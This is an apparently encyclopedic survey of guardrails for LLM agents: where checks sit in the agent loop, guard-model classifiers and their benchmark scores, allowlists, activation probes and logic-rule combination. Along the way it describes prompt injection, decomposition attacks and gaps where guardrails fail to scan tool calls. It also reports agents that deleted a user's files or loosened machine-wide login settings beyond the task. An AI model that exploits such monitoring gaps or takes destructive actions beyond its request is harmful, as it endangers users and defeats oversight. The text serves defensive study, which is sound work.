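# Guardrails for unsafe user instructions in LLM agents

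## Agents, requests and the points where a check can sit

An LLM agent is a large language model that reads a request, then plans, calls outside software and reads the results in a loop until the task ends. People use these agents for programming, web browsing and office work. A guardrail is a check outside the agent's model that can allow, block or redirect what the agent does. Some guardrails are classifiers that read the request before any work starts. Others apply logical rules from a written policy or use a second language model to review each planned action. A few translate the user's instruction into formal logic and test the agent's actions against it.

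### The agent loop

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. OpenAI, in its guide to building agents, names two further parts, tools and instructions, and the tools make the difference. A tool is a function in ordinary software. When the model writes a tool call, which is a structured command with the tool's name and its arguments, the surrounding program runs it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, set out the sequence for ReAct, an agent design in which the model reasons before each act:

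1. The model reads the history so far (the request and every earlier plan, call and result) and writes a plan for its next step.
2. It chooses a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The program runs the tool and returns the result.
4. The program adds the plan, the call and the result to the history, and the next step begins.

The loop ends when the model writes its reply instead of calling another tool, or when the system halts it. The full record of the run is called its trajectory.

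Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something, for example by writing files, sending emails or running commands. A plain chatbot has neither, so it can do harm only through its words, which a person still has to act on. An agent with execution tools can send money to a stranger partway through a task and still end with a polite, accurate summary.

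An agent can also cause harm when the user isn't malicious. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, described how Anthropic's Claude deleted his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes while renumbering pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox, but an email sent to a stranger can't be recovered from a backup.

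Retrieval tools also expose an agent to prompt injection. An attacker can plant an instruction in a web page, document or email, and an agent that reads it may follow it as if it came from the user. Kim and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, and call it direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input.

### Four requests to an office assistant

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that can read and send email, read and delete files, and make payments. Four requests to the assistant go wrong in different ways.

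| Name | What the user asks | Where the harm lies |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing request | "Write to our customers as their bank and ask for their passwords." | In the request as a whole |
| Invoice request | "Pay this month's suppliers, and send $4,000 to my own account as if I were one of them." | In one clause of a legitimate job |
| Disk-space request | "Free up disk space on the shared drive." | In the circumstances: the drive holds the only backup of the accounts |
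| Split request | Three messages: find a colleague's travel dates; find her home address; email both to an outside address | In the sum of the messages |

The phishing request contains nothing worth saving, so the agent can simply refuse it, but a flat refusal of the invoice request leaves the suppliers unpaid. Sun and colleagues studied a similar case, in which legitimate tasks contain a prompt injection. Even when existing guardrails detected the risk, the agent preserved the user's real task in fewer than 2.31% of cases. Their system can therefore send the plan back to the agent for revision, as well as letting it proceed or refusing it.

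Nobody means any harm in the disk-space request. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain that better-written instructions will not eliminate such cases, because a user would have to list every constraint and expectation that bears on the task, which is infeasible and defeats the purpose of asking in plain language. One of their agents, asked to set up a single restricted account, enabled password login for the entire machine. They also built a system that searches for small, still harmless rewordings of ordinary computer tasks that lead an agent to cause damage. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, it succeeded for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks. Failures of this kind are evidently not hard to find, but the rate is weak evidence of how often ordinary users encounter them, because it comes from a deliberate search on a 2025 model.

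Papers call the split request a decomposition attack. A personal assistant routinely looks up travel dates and addresses, so only someone who reads all three messages together would notice that a stranger is about to learn when a house will be empty.

### Request, plan, tool call, reply

A request check judges the request before the agent starts work, so it can stop the phishing request before any harm is done, provided that the agent waits for the verdict. OpenAI's agent software also lets the check run in parallel with the agent, but OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the slower, blocking mode where starting the agent is costly or risky. A request check cannot take into account anything the agent discovers later. The request to "free up disk space" looks harmless, and the agent finds the backup only when it lists the drive. A request check also cannot catch an injected instruction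 in a document that the agent has yet to open.

At the next stage, a check can read the agent's plan. A step such as "Delete the largest folder" is a warning sign that is easy to act on, since the agent can simply plan again. However, a plan is only the model's own account of what it will do next. Jones and colleagues, who use written reasoning to tell deliberate harm from clumsiness, acknowledge that it does not always reflect how the model reached its action. Sun and colleagues partly avoid this problem by giving their guardrail both the plan and the proposed tool call.

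An action check examines a tool call before it runs, including the actual payee, amount or file path. This is the last chance to stop an irreversible action. Microsoft gives the example of an email agent that must not write to people outside the company. The check looks at the recipient's address in the call and blocks the call if the address is external, whatever the conversation was about. The check delays every call, and a harmful call may look ordinary in isolation. For example, deleting an old folder is a normal part of a clean-up.

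A reply check judges the final answer before the user receives it. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a guardrail system, places its check there because checking after each call would slow the whole run. The guardrail receives the full trajectory along with the draft answer, so it has more information than any earlier check. It is in time to catch dangerous text or private data in the reply, but it is too late for the $4,000 and can only raise an alert.

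Commercial products divide the loop slightly differently. Microsoft's Foundry platform offers four points for checks: user input, tool call, tool response and final output. It has no separate point for the plan, but tool responses are a natural place to look for prompt injection. Developers have to switch these points on, and the settings can mislead them because an agent's guardrail completely overrides that of its underlying model. If a developer sets the agent's violence filter only on input and output, its tool calls are not scanned for violence. OpenAI's software can mislead developers in a similar way. Its input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and its output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output. OpenAI therefore advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

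### Two questions that look like one

Asking whether an agent's action is safe usually means asking both whether the request is acceptable and whether the action follows from it. An action can pass either test and fail the other.

| | The action follows from the request | The action does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable request | The assistant pays the invoice that the user named | The assistant has to summarise the inbox, and forwards it to a stranger because an email told it to |
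| Unacceptable request | The assistant sends the fake bank email | The assistant has to write fake bank emails, and deletes the customer list |

A check that only compares actions with the request will approve every step of the phishing job, because each step is what the user wanted. The forwarding will get past a check that judges only the request, because the user asked only for an inbox summary.

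*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) measured the second failure by testing guard models, which are language models that judge whether a text or an action is safe, on individual tool calls. Qwen3Guard, a text moderation model, flagged 85% of the unsafe or questionable calls in runs from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests. It flagged 1.7% of such calls in runs from AgentDojo, where the user's task is harmless and the threat comes from prompt injection. Mou and colleagues trained their own guard model to first judge separately whether the request is harmful and whether the action is linked to an injected instruction, and then rate the action.

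The disk-space request shows that the second question needs care. Deleting the backup follows from the literal request, because it frees disk space, but not from what the user meant. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) draw a related distinction between an action that is harmful in itself and one that is inappropriate given the user's context, and they argue that a single "unsafe" label blurs the two. Their guard model can execute, refuse or ask the user. Asking seems clearly right for the backup, because it takes one message and only the user knows whether another copy exists.

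### The general form of an action check

Mou and colleagues write the job of an action check as a function, which in words is

y = f(action, history, request, tool descriptions)

where y is the verdict on one planned tool call. For the disk-space request, the action is a delete command with a folder's path. The history contains the listing in which the agent came across a folder of backups. The request is the user's sentence, and the tool description states whether deletion is permanent or moves files to a recycle bin. Each input matters to some case. Without the request, a check cannot tell a payment that the user ordered from one that an attacker injected, and without the history the last message of the split request is just an email with an attachment. The formula also marks a limit. If the agent never listed the folder, the fact that it holds the only backup is in none of the four inputs,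 and no choice of f will recover it.

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) includes a typical check. A language model receives the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the proposed tool call, the tool's formal description and notes on its effects, but not the agent's reasoning. It answers "allow" or "block", and a block ends the run. If the check crashes, times out or returns something unreadable, that also counts as a block, which engineers call failing closed.

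### Recall, false alarms and the two area scores

Suppose a check reviews 100 tool calls by the office assistant, 10 of them harmful, and flags 8 of the harmful calls and 9 of the 90 harmless ones. Its recall, the share of harmful calls that it flags, is 8/10 or 80%. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless calls that it flags, is 9/90 or 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged calls that are harmful, is only 8/17 or 47%.

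Recall alone doesn't show that a check works well, because a check that flags everything scores 100%. In tests by Mou and colleagues, OpenAI's older model GPT-4o caught all 352 unsafe calls from AgentDojo. But its accuracy over all 1,220 calls was only 55.74%, so it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 62%. Most developers would prefer the guard model trained by Mou and colleagues, which had a recall of 89% on the same calls and, by the same arithmetic, a false-positive rate of about 7%.

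Many checks produce a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the number of false alarms. AUC and AUPRC summarise a check's performance over all thresholds, and a perfect check gets 1 on both. AUC is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. If two harmful calls score 0.9 and 0.4, and four harmless calls score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful call scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.875.

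AUPRC summarizes precision as the threshold falls, and is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each harmful case. At 0.9 the only alarm is correct, so precision is 1. At 0.4 two of three alarms are correct, so precision is 0.67. The average is 0.83. If there were ten harmless calls at each of the four harmless scores instead of one, AUC would stay at 0.875, but only 2 of 12 alarms would be correct at the second harmful call, and AUPRC would drop to 0.58. Harmful requests are presumably rare in a real office, so an AUPRC from a test set that is half harmful will overstate how well a check would perform there.

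### Guardrails and safety training

Safety training changes the model itself so that it refuses harmful tasks, while a guardrail controls what gets through without changing the model. Anthropic (2026) reports results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, without added safeguards. In a coding test, it refused 84.3% of harmful requests and helped with 98.9% of sensitive but permitted ones. Counting a refusal as a detection, its recall was 84.3% and its false-positive rate was about 1%. It also refused 82.6% of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, compared with 58.9% for its predecessor. Progress is fast, but the model still fails to refuse roughly one harmful task in six.

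Safety training in conversation also carries over imperfectly to actions. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's assessment that its standard training was probably less effective when an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, worked through a graphical interface. A newer model can also be worse in some respects. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. An outside check stays in place when a company upgrades its assistant to a new model. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that such a check can catch the trained model's remaining mistakes without retraining the agent.

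A company may also have its own rules, such as a ban on outside recipients. No AI developer will train a model on one company's ban. The company can write it into the agent's instructions, but Microsoft warns that such instructions are not enforceable because they are in the same stream of text as user input and any text an attacker has planted. A guardrail can enforce the ban at the tool call.

Training the model to refuse unsafe requests is still necessary, because a guardrail works from a partial record and makes errors. A model that refuses the phishing request on its own leaves fewer bad calls for the guardrail to catch. Training and guardrails also work better when the agent has limited powers. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) argues that filtering at run time usually won't make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools and a poorly defined job. If the assistant's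 payment tool can pay only approved suppliers, it won't send the $4,000 in the invoice request, even if every check misses the request.

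## Classifiers that read the request before the agent starts

Developers usually check requests to an agent with a guard model originally built for chatbots. Later guard models followed the design of Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. According to *Opir* (2026), most current guard models are ordinary language models fine-tuned to write a verdict in a fixed format, usually with a written policy in the prompt.

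### From a list of harms to a verdict

The first Llama Guard checked for six kinds of harm: violence and hate, sexual content, weapons, controlled substances, self-harm and criminal planning. This type of guard model handles a request in five steps.

1. The software puts the list of harm categories into a template, along with instructions about the form of the answer.
2. It inserts the user's request, and any earlier messages, at a marked place in the template.
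3. The guard model reads the whole text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.
4. The software turns the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" into a probability.
5. It compares the probability with a threshold and either blocks the request or passes it to the agent.

If the verdict is "unsafe", the model goes on to name the category. With z(unsafe) and z(safe) as the two scores, the probability in step 4 is

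p(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / (exp(z(unsafe)) + exp(z(safe)))

so only the gap between the scores matters. Suppose that "unsafe" scores 2 points higher than "safe" for the phishing request, and 0.4 points lower for the invoice request, where most of the text is about paying suppliers. The probabilities are 0.88 and 0.40. A threshold of 0.5 stops only the phishing request, and a threshold of 0.3 stops both, along with more of the harmless requests. A developer who simply accepts whichever word the model writes has in effect chosen 0.5. The developers of *PGuard* (2026) instead set their thresholds on a separate set of labelled examples, which is better practice because a probability of 0.5 from one guard model can mean something quite different from 0.5 from another.

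Training methods for these classifiers have changed less than the amount of training data. A table in *TRACE* (2026) lists 13,997 training examples for Meta's first Llama Guard, 1.19 million for Alibaba's Qwen3Guard (2025), and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard (2026).

### Qwen3Guard and its third verdict

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists eight kinds of harmful content, including violence, non-violent crime, personal information and copyright violation. It adds a ninth category for requests, which covers attempts to override the model's instructions. The phishing request fits easily under non-violent crime, but a request to delete the only backup of a company's accounts doesn't fit any of the categories, because the Qwen Team wrote the list for things a chatbot might say.

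Much of the training data is synthetic. The team wrote some requests in pairs, such as one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, so that the guard model wouldn't learn to treat the word "make" as suspicious. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and the team checked the method against a smaller set that people had labelled.

Qwen3Guard labels content "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", which means that its harmfulness depends on the context or on the company's policy. Strict mode treats "controversial" as unsafe and loose mode treats it as safe, so in practice the modes work like two preset thresholds. To find controversial examples, the team split its training data in half and trained a strict and a lenient classifier on each half, by varying the proportions of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked an example as controversial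 when the two classifiers disagreed. These may not be the examples that a particular company would want to check again.

### How one guard model gets very different scores

Most comparisons of guard models report F1, which combines precision P and recall R in one number:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a check with 80% recall and 47% precision has an F1 of 59%. On seven English benchmarks of harmful requests, the Qwen Team reports an average F1 of 90.0 for its largest guard model, against 79.4 for Llama Guard 3 and 75.9 for Llama Guard 4. But that average uses whichever of the model's two modes, strict or loose, did better on each benchmark. Strict mode leads by 15 points on one benchmark and loose mode by 14 on another. A company has to choose a mode before it knows which requests will arrive, and with either mode fixed, the average is about 86. That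 is well ahead of both Llama Guard models but slightly behind PolyGuard, another open guard model in the same table, at 87.0.

Two independent comparisons from 2026 disagree even more sharply. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested request checks on 1,100 clearly harmful requests and 300 clearly harmless ones, and Qwen3Guard came first. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 samples. A smaller Qwen3Guard had the highest recall, but the precision and recall they report imply that it also had a high false-positive rate.

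| Test | Guard model and mode | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waibl and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| Harsh and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 4B, strict | 84.0% | 46% |
| Harsh and colleagues | Qwen3Guard 4B, loose | 46.8% | 7% |

The test material probably explains the jump from 0% to 46%, which the difference in model size can't plausibly account for. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out borderline cases, and even a perfect score on 300 harmless requests is compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 1%. Harsh and colleagues took all of their safe samples and 73% of their unsafe ones from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of snippets of web text. An automatic tool had scored each snippet for toxicity, and a score above 0.5 counted as unsafe. Much of this test therefore measures whether a guard model's labels match that tool's toxicity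 scores.

Harsh and colleagues argue that recall should be the primary metric because missing harmful content is worse than flagging safe content. But an office assistant that blocked anything like 46% of the staff's harmless requests would be hard to accept. Their collection also includes 257 samples from two sets of plainly forbidden requests, which are much closer to what an agent might receive. On the smaller set, all five of the leading guard models flagged at least 99%. On the larger one, four of the five flagged everything, but Qwen3Guard, which performed best overall, flagged only 54.5%. A developer choosing a request check should probably give these 257 samples more weight than the 67,521 snippets.

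Bigger guard models aren't reliably better. Harsh and colleagues say that recall falls as model size increases, but the correlation they calculate is slightly positive (0.21) and far from statistically significant. Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, caught 33% of the unsafe samples, while a model with half a billion caught 64%. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a request guard with 0.8 billion parameters averages an F1 of 90.9 on the seven benchmarks the Qwen Team used. It misses 9.5% of harmful requests and flags 4.3% of harmless ones.

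A general-purpose model can also judge requests, but more slowly. Waibl and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and it matched Qwen3Guard within the margin of error but took 0.72 seconds per request, compared with 0.19 for Qwen3Guard. In their first run, a small Mistral model scored about 97%, but a modified Mistral model had written some of the harmful examples. After other models paraphrased those examples, its score dropped to 94%, while no other guard's score changed materially. Anyone who tests a guard model on examples from a related model should expect a similarly inflated score.

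These tables omit some of the most important filters, including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic trains these on synthetic examples generated from a written set of principles and runs them around its own models. Waibl and colleagues left the classifiers out because other companies can't put them in front of their own systems.

### Policies supplied at run time

Most guard models learn their harm categories during training. *Opir* points out that changing these categories means reworking the prompt or retraining the model. That is awkward for a company whose main worry is, say, unapproved payments to suppliers.

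OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) has no built-in policy. The developer writes one, and the model reads it with each request. *TWGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model for Taiwan, had to supply a policy to test gpt-oss-safeguard and used the Llama Guard template. The company with the supplier problem could write its own rule and revise it the next morning without changing the model.

The drawback is that the model's accuracy depends on how well its policy is written. In *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard averages 84.7 across languages, compared with 63.3 for Llama Guard 4. Harsh and colleagues found the reverse order, with gpt-oss-safeguard catching 25% of unsafe samples and Llama Guard 4 catching 33%. The two studies used different measures and test sets, so the policy text may not fully explain the reversal. Still, a published score for this kind of guard model reflects both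 the model and the particular policy it was tested with, so a company with a different policy should run its own test.

### Admitting only requests within the agent's job

For an agent with a narrow job, it may be easier to list what users are allowed to ask than to anticipate every harmful request. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind that Uber runs in production. A language model drafts the list of permitted requests, called an allowlist, from the agent's code, tools and instructions. The check then runs on real traffic for a while without blocking anything, so that developers can add legitimate requests missing from the draft.

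To compare this with other policies, Pal and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,180 requests and agent replies for four imaginary assistants, which handle office work, team chat, banking and travel. Some of the hardest cases are sensible requests sent to the wrong assistant, such as asking the banking assistant to book a hotel. They ran the same classifier on every message and changed only the policy in its prompt.

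| Policy in the prompt | Attacks blocked | Out-of-scope messages blocked | Legitimate messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| General description of the agent | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, first version | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist, revised | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist of forbidden requests | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Allowlist and blocklist | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist does badly on out-of-scope messages because nobody thinks to forbid requests like hotel bookings at a bank. Pal and colleagues conclude that adding a blocklist to the allowlist isn't worthwhile, because it more than doubles the share of legitimate messages blocked. That conclusion seems too hasty for an agent that moves money. The combination also cuts the share of bad messages that get through from 4.7% to 2.0%, and some banks would accept more blocked legitimate messages in exchange.

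This test favored the version of the classifier that was given allowlists over the version given only a general description, because Pal and colleagues based the benchmark's labels on the same allowlists. Their figures from production are better evidence. They report that the check wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of interactions and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. A stronger model proposes labels for the production samples, and reviewers decide the cases where it disagrees with the check, along with a sample of those where the two agree.

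Pal and colleagues designed the classifier to be fast. It is a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, only about 3 billion of which are active for each token, and it outputs a single token, "allow" or "block". About 93% of the prompt text stays the same between calls, so the server stores the results for that part and processes only the rest. Nine in ten calls finish within about 61 milliseconds, excluding network time. They gave up some security for usability. In their trials, the chosen model let through 15% of a set of generic attacks, compared with 7% for a smaller Qwen3 model. But the smaller model blocked between 7% and 15% of legitimate requests, while the chosen model blocked at most 1%.

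The phishing request would fail this check, because nobody's job at the company involves writing to customers as their bank. The invoice request is harder because it combines a legitimate task with an illegitimate one. Pal and colleagues tested 180 messages of this kind, and the check blocked 92.2% of them. Blocking the invoice request would protect the $4,000 but also leave the suppliers unpaid. The disk-space request would pass, because tidying a shared drive is a normal task for an office assistant. Pal and colleagues make no claim about harm spread over several messages or about the tool calls an agent makes while it works.

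A filter can make a response worse even when it is right to block the request. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three guard models placed in front of language models that received dangerous medical questions. The quality of the refusals fell, which the paper attributes to the filters replacing the more considered refusal that the model would have written with a stock message.

### Reading the agent's activations

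A guard model can also use the agent's own processing of a request instead of reading the text again. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces activations, long lists of numbers that represent what the model has taken from the text so far. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) uses the agent's activations to detect requests for information that the person asking shouldn't receive. Whether a request is acceptable depends on who makes it. An assistant with access to a patient's records may give policy details to an insurer handling a claim, but it shouldn't give that insurer information meant for the patient's doctor.

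The filter is a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers there is. Das and Fioretto collect the activations a at one layer for many acceptable and unacceptable requests, and fit a weight for each number by logistic regression. For a new request the filter computes

s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d

and flags the request if s reaches a threshold. For a model with 7 billion parameters this takes about 7,000 arithmetic operations, whereas Llama Guard 4 needs 2.67 trillion to read the same request.

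In a test with an insurance assistant, the probe flagged every improper request and no proper ones. Llama Guard 4 also flagged every improper request, but it flagged 76% of the proper ones too, even though Das and Fioretto had given it the privacy rules. The probe added 0.055 milliseconds to a normal run, and Llama Guard added 381. The probe can be slower when a request is blocked, because the agent's model has to process the request before the probe has anything to measure. With a 32-billion-parameter agent, this took 632 milliseconds, compared with 549 for Llama Guard.

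The perfect score may overstate how well the probe handles new requests. Das and Fioretto made the 16,000 test cases by pairing about 80 distinct requests with 200 customer profiles. They ensured that no identical pair appeared in both the training and test data, but the same request could appear in both with different customers. A probe that had partly memorised the wording would do well on this test. Llama Guard's result doesn't have this problem, because the model wasn't trained on these requests.

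Das and Fioretto also tried to build a general-purpose filter. They trained a probe on 2,000 ordinary attack prompts and 2,000 harmless ones, then tested it on the insurance requests. Its accuracy never exceeded 65% at any layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. Probes for two privacy settings, insurance and scheduling, also had almost nothing in common, since their weights pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. A company would therefore need a probe for each kind of rule, and Das and Fioretto advise retraining it whenever someone fine-tunes the agent's model. Training a probe takes little compute, so this may be tolerable. A bigger obstacle is that a company that rents its model through an online service usually can't see the activations.

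### Guard models that write out their reasoning

Other guard models spend more computation on each request. In *GuardReasoner*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained models to explain a case step by step before giving a verdict. They took labelled conversations from four existing collections, gave GPT-4o each request, reply and correct label, and asked it to write the reasoning that connects them. This produced about 127,000 samples with 460,000 reasoning steps.

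Training had two stages. In the first, the guard model learned to reproduce the reasoning and the verdict. In the second, Liu and colleagues had the trained model answer each example several times, and kept the examples on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. They then trained it to prefer a correct answer, with its reasoning, over an incorrect one. Harder examples counted for more, with a weight of

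α = 1 + Norm(number of wrong answers − number of right answers)

where Norm scales the difference to lie between −0.2 and 0.2. An example that the model usually got wrong could thus count for up to 1.2, and one that it usually got right for as little as 0.8.

The largest version of GuardReasoner, with 8 billion parameters, averages an F1 of 84.1 over three tasks: judging requests, judging replies, and recognising refusals. Llama Guard 3, which has the same base model, averages 63.3, and GPT-4o with a prompt to reason step by step averages 78.6. Only the first task matters for a request check, and the gains there are smaller. GuardReasoner scores 81.1 on requests, compared with 68.5 for Llama Guard 3 and 78.0 for GPT-4o.

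Llama Guard 3 had different training data, so this comparison can't show what the reasoning contributes. Liu and colleagues ran a fairer test by training the same base models on the same datasets without the reasoning.

| Model size | F1 on requests, no reasoning | After stage one | After stage two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 70.7 | 78.6 | 77.2 |
| 3 billion | 78.1 | 80.0 | 80.8 |
| 8 billion | 66.1 | 80.4 | 81.1 |

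Reasoning helps at every size, by 2 to 14 points. The 14-point gain is suspicious because, without reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter model does much worse than the 3-billion one, and worse than an 8-billion model trained on only one of the four collections, which reached 74.3. Something seems to have gone wrong in that training run, and a more cautious estimate of the benefit on requests would be a few points. The second stage adds less than a point at the two larger sizes and lowers the score by more than a point at the smallest.

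The written reasoning can also help people correct benchmark labels. Liu and colleagues asked three people to relabel cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the benchmark, and showed them its explanations. After the corrections, GuardReasoner's F1 on requests rose from 81.1 to 89.9, while GPT-4o's rose only from 78.0 to 81.3. The procedure favours GuardReasoner, since the annotators saw its arguments and reviewed only its apparent mistakes. Still, if even half of the corrections are right, the benchmarks contain enough bad labels that a lead of two or three points between guard models means very little.

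The 3-billion-parameter version of GuardReasoner did worse in an outside comparison by Harsh and colleagues. It caught 51% of the unsafe samples and came tenth out of 14, behind several guard models that don't reason. It did catch 88% of the violent content and 92% of the self-harm content. Most of its misses were in profanity and harassment, which matter less when guarding a payment tool.

The 8-billion-parameter model writes 260 tokens per request, compared with 17 for the version without reasoning. The average time rises from 14 to 36 milliseconds on one high-end graphics processor. These times presumably come from processing many requests in parallel, so a single user would wait longer. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) proposes a way to avoid generating most of this text. Its guard model reasons in internal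 representations, and a second small add-on to the same base model reconstructs a written account of the reasoning when someone wants one. Even the slower method looks fast enough for checking an agent's requests, because the check runs once per request and the agent may then work for minutes.

### AgentHarm and harmful requests to agents

Nearly all of these scores come from text written for chatbots. AgentHarm, which Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues published in 2024, is the standard collection of harmful requests to agents. It has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime and harassment, and 440 tasks counting variations in wording and detail. Each task takes several tool calls to complete. The tools are simulated, so an agent that agrees to send a threatening email doesn't send a real one.

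AgentHarm scores how much of the task the agent completes, as well as whether it refuses. A refusal rate alone would treat an agent that agrees to a harmful task but fails at it as equally dangerous to one that carries it out. This matters most when someone has tricked a model into cooperating, because the trick may also make the model less competent. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that needs similar tools and steps. If an agent completes 80% of the steps in the harmless tasks but 20% in the harmful ones, it has the skills, and something other than ability is holding it back. If it completes 20% of both, its low harm score is weak evidence of safety.

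The twins are also useful for testing a request check, because a check that reacts to the topic or the tools rather than the purpose will flag both members of a pair. Pal and colleagues used only harmful requests, adapting 104 of them to their four assistants to see whether a limit on an agent's job also stops misuse that other people had thought of.

AgentHarm is a favourable test for request checks in one respect, because the user usually states the harmful purpose in the request. That may be why Qwen3Guard caught many more of the bad tool calls in AgentHarm runs than in runs where the user was harmless and the threat came from an injected instruction.

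## Combining harm scores with logical rules

A guard model that scores each kind of harm separately produces a dozen or more scores, which the developer has to combine into one decision. Taking the highest score is easy, but it ignores how the categories are related. For example, if a request scores 0.8 for "self-harm instructions" and only 0.3 for "self-harm", at least one of the scores is probably wrong, since instructions for self-harm are by definition about self-harm. *R2-Guard* (Kang and Li, 2024) presents a guardrail that expresses these relations as logical rules and combines them with the scores.

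### Direct rules, indirect rules and weights

R2-Guard first uses ordinary classifiers, such as Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service, to score the text for each category and for "unsafe" as a whole. A reasoning component then adjusts the "unsafe" score using two types of rules. Direct rules link a category to the verdict, as in "self-harm implies unsafe". Indirect rules link categories to each other, as in "self-harm instructions imply self-harm". In a later conference version of the paper, Kang and Li (2025) list all 52 rules: 35 direct rules, one for each category from four classifiers, and 17 indirect rules.

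A text breaks the rule "self-harm implies unsafe" only if it involves self-harm and is safe, so a text unrelated to self-harm always satisfies the rule. R2-Guard applies such rules using a Markov logic network, a method that Richardson and Domingos introduced in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006). In this method, breaking a rule makes a situation less probable, and a number called the rule weight determines how much less. Strict logic would exclude the situation entirely, which is too severe when the rules have exceptions and the classifiers make mistakes.

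Domingos and Lowd (2019), in *Unifying Logical and Statistical AI with Markov Logic*, work out the case of a single rule. If A is certain and there is no other evidence about B, the probability of B is

1 / (1 + e^(−w))

where w is the rule weight. A weight of 0 gives 0.5, so the rule has no effect. A weight of 2 gives 0.88, and as the weight grows the probability approaches 1, as in ordinary logic.

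### Four possible worlds

A possible world is one way of assigning true or false to every category and to "unsafe". The reasoning component calculates a factor for each world:

F(world) = (product of the classifier likelihoods) × exp(sum of the weights of the satisfied rules)

If a statement has a score of p, its likelihood is p in worlds where it is true and 1 − p in worlds where it is false. The probability that the text is unsafe is then

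P(unsafe) = (sum of F over worlds where "unsafe" is true) / (sum of F over all worlds)

The simplest case has one category, self-harm, and one rule, "self-harm implies unsafe". Suppose the rule has a weight of 2, and a text scores 0.8 for self-harm and 0.4 for "unsafe". Each world that satisfies the rule gets an extra factor of e², or about 7.39.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Classifier likelihood | Rule satisfied? | F |
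|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | Yes | 0.887 |
| False | True | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | Yes | 0.591 |
| True | False | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | No | 0.480 |
| True | True | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | Yes | 2.365 |

The weights of the two worlds where "unsafe" is true add up to 2.956, and the weights of all four add up to 4.323, so P(unsafe) is 0.68. With a threshold of 0.5, the text would have passed on the classifier's own score of 0.40, but with the rule the guardrail blocks it. If the self-harm score were 0.1, P(unsafe) would be only 0.42.

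Kang and Li give an example with more categories, a passage about a distressed woman who wants to hurt herself. None of the classifier scores reaches 0.5. The "unsafe" score is 0.48, and the rules raise it to 0.63.

### Direct rules can't clear a false alarm

The calculation is easier to follow in odds, which are the probability of "unsafe" divided by the probability of "not unsafe". Worlds where "unsafe" is true satisfy every direct rule. Worlds where it is false lose a factor of e^w for each category that is true. With direct rules alone, the sums therefore simplify to

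odds after = odds before / [(1 − p₁(1 − e^(−w₁))) × (1 − p₂(1 − e^(−w₂))) × …]

with one bracket for each category. If no weight is negative, no bracket can exceed 1, so the odds can rise or stay the same but can't fall. Indirect rules don't mention "unsafe". They can change how much the score rises, but they can't take it below its starting point.

R2-Guard therefore can't correct a false alarm. If the classifiers give a harmless question about the history of poisons an "unsafe" score of 0.6, the rules will either leave it at 0.6 or raise it. Only a rule that ends in "not unsafe" could lower the score, and none of the 52 rules does.

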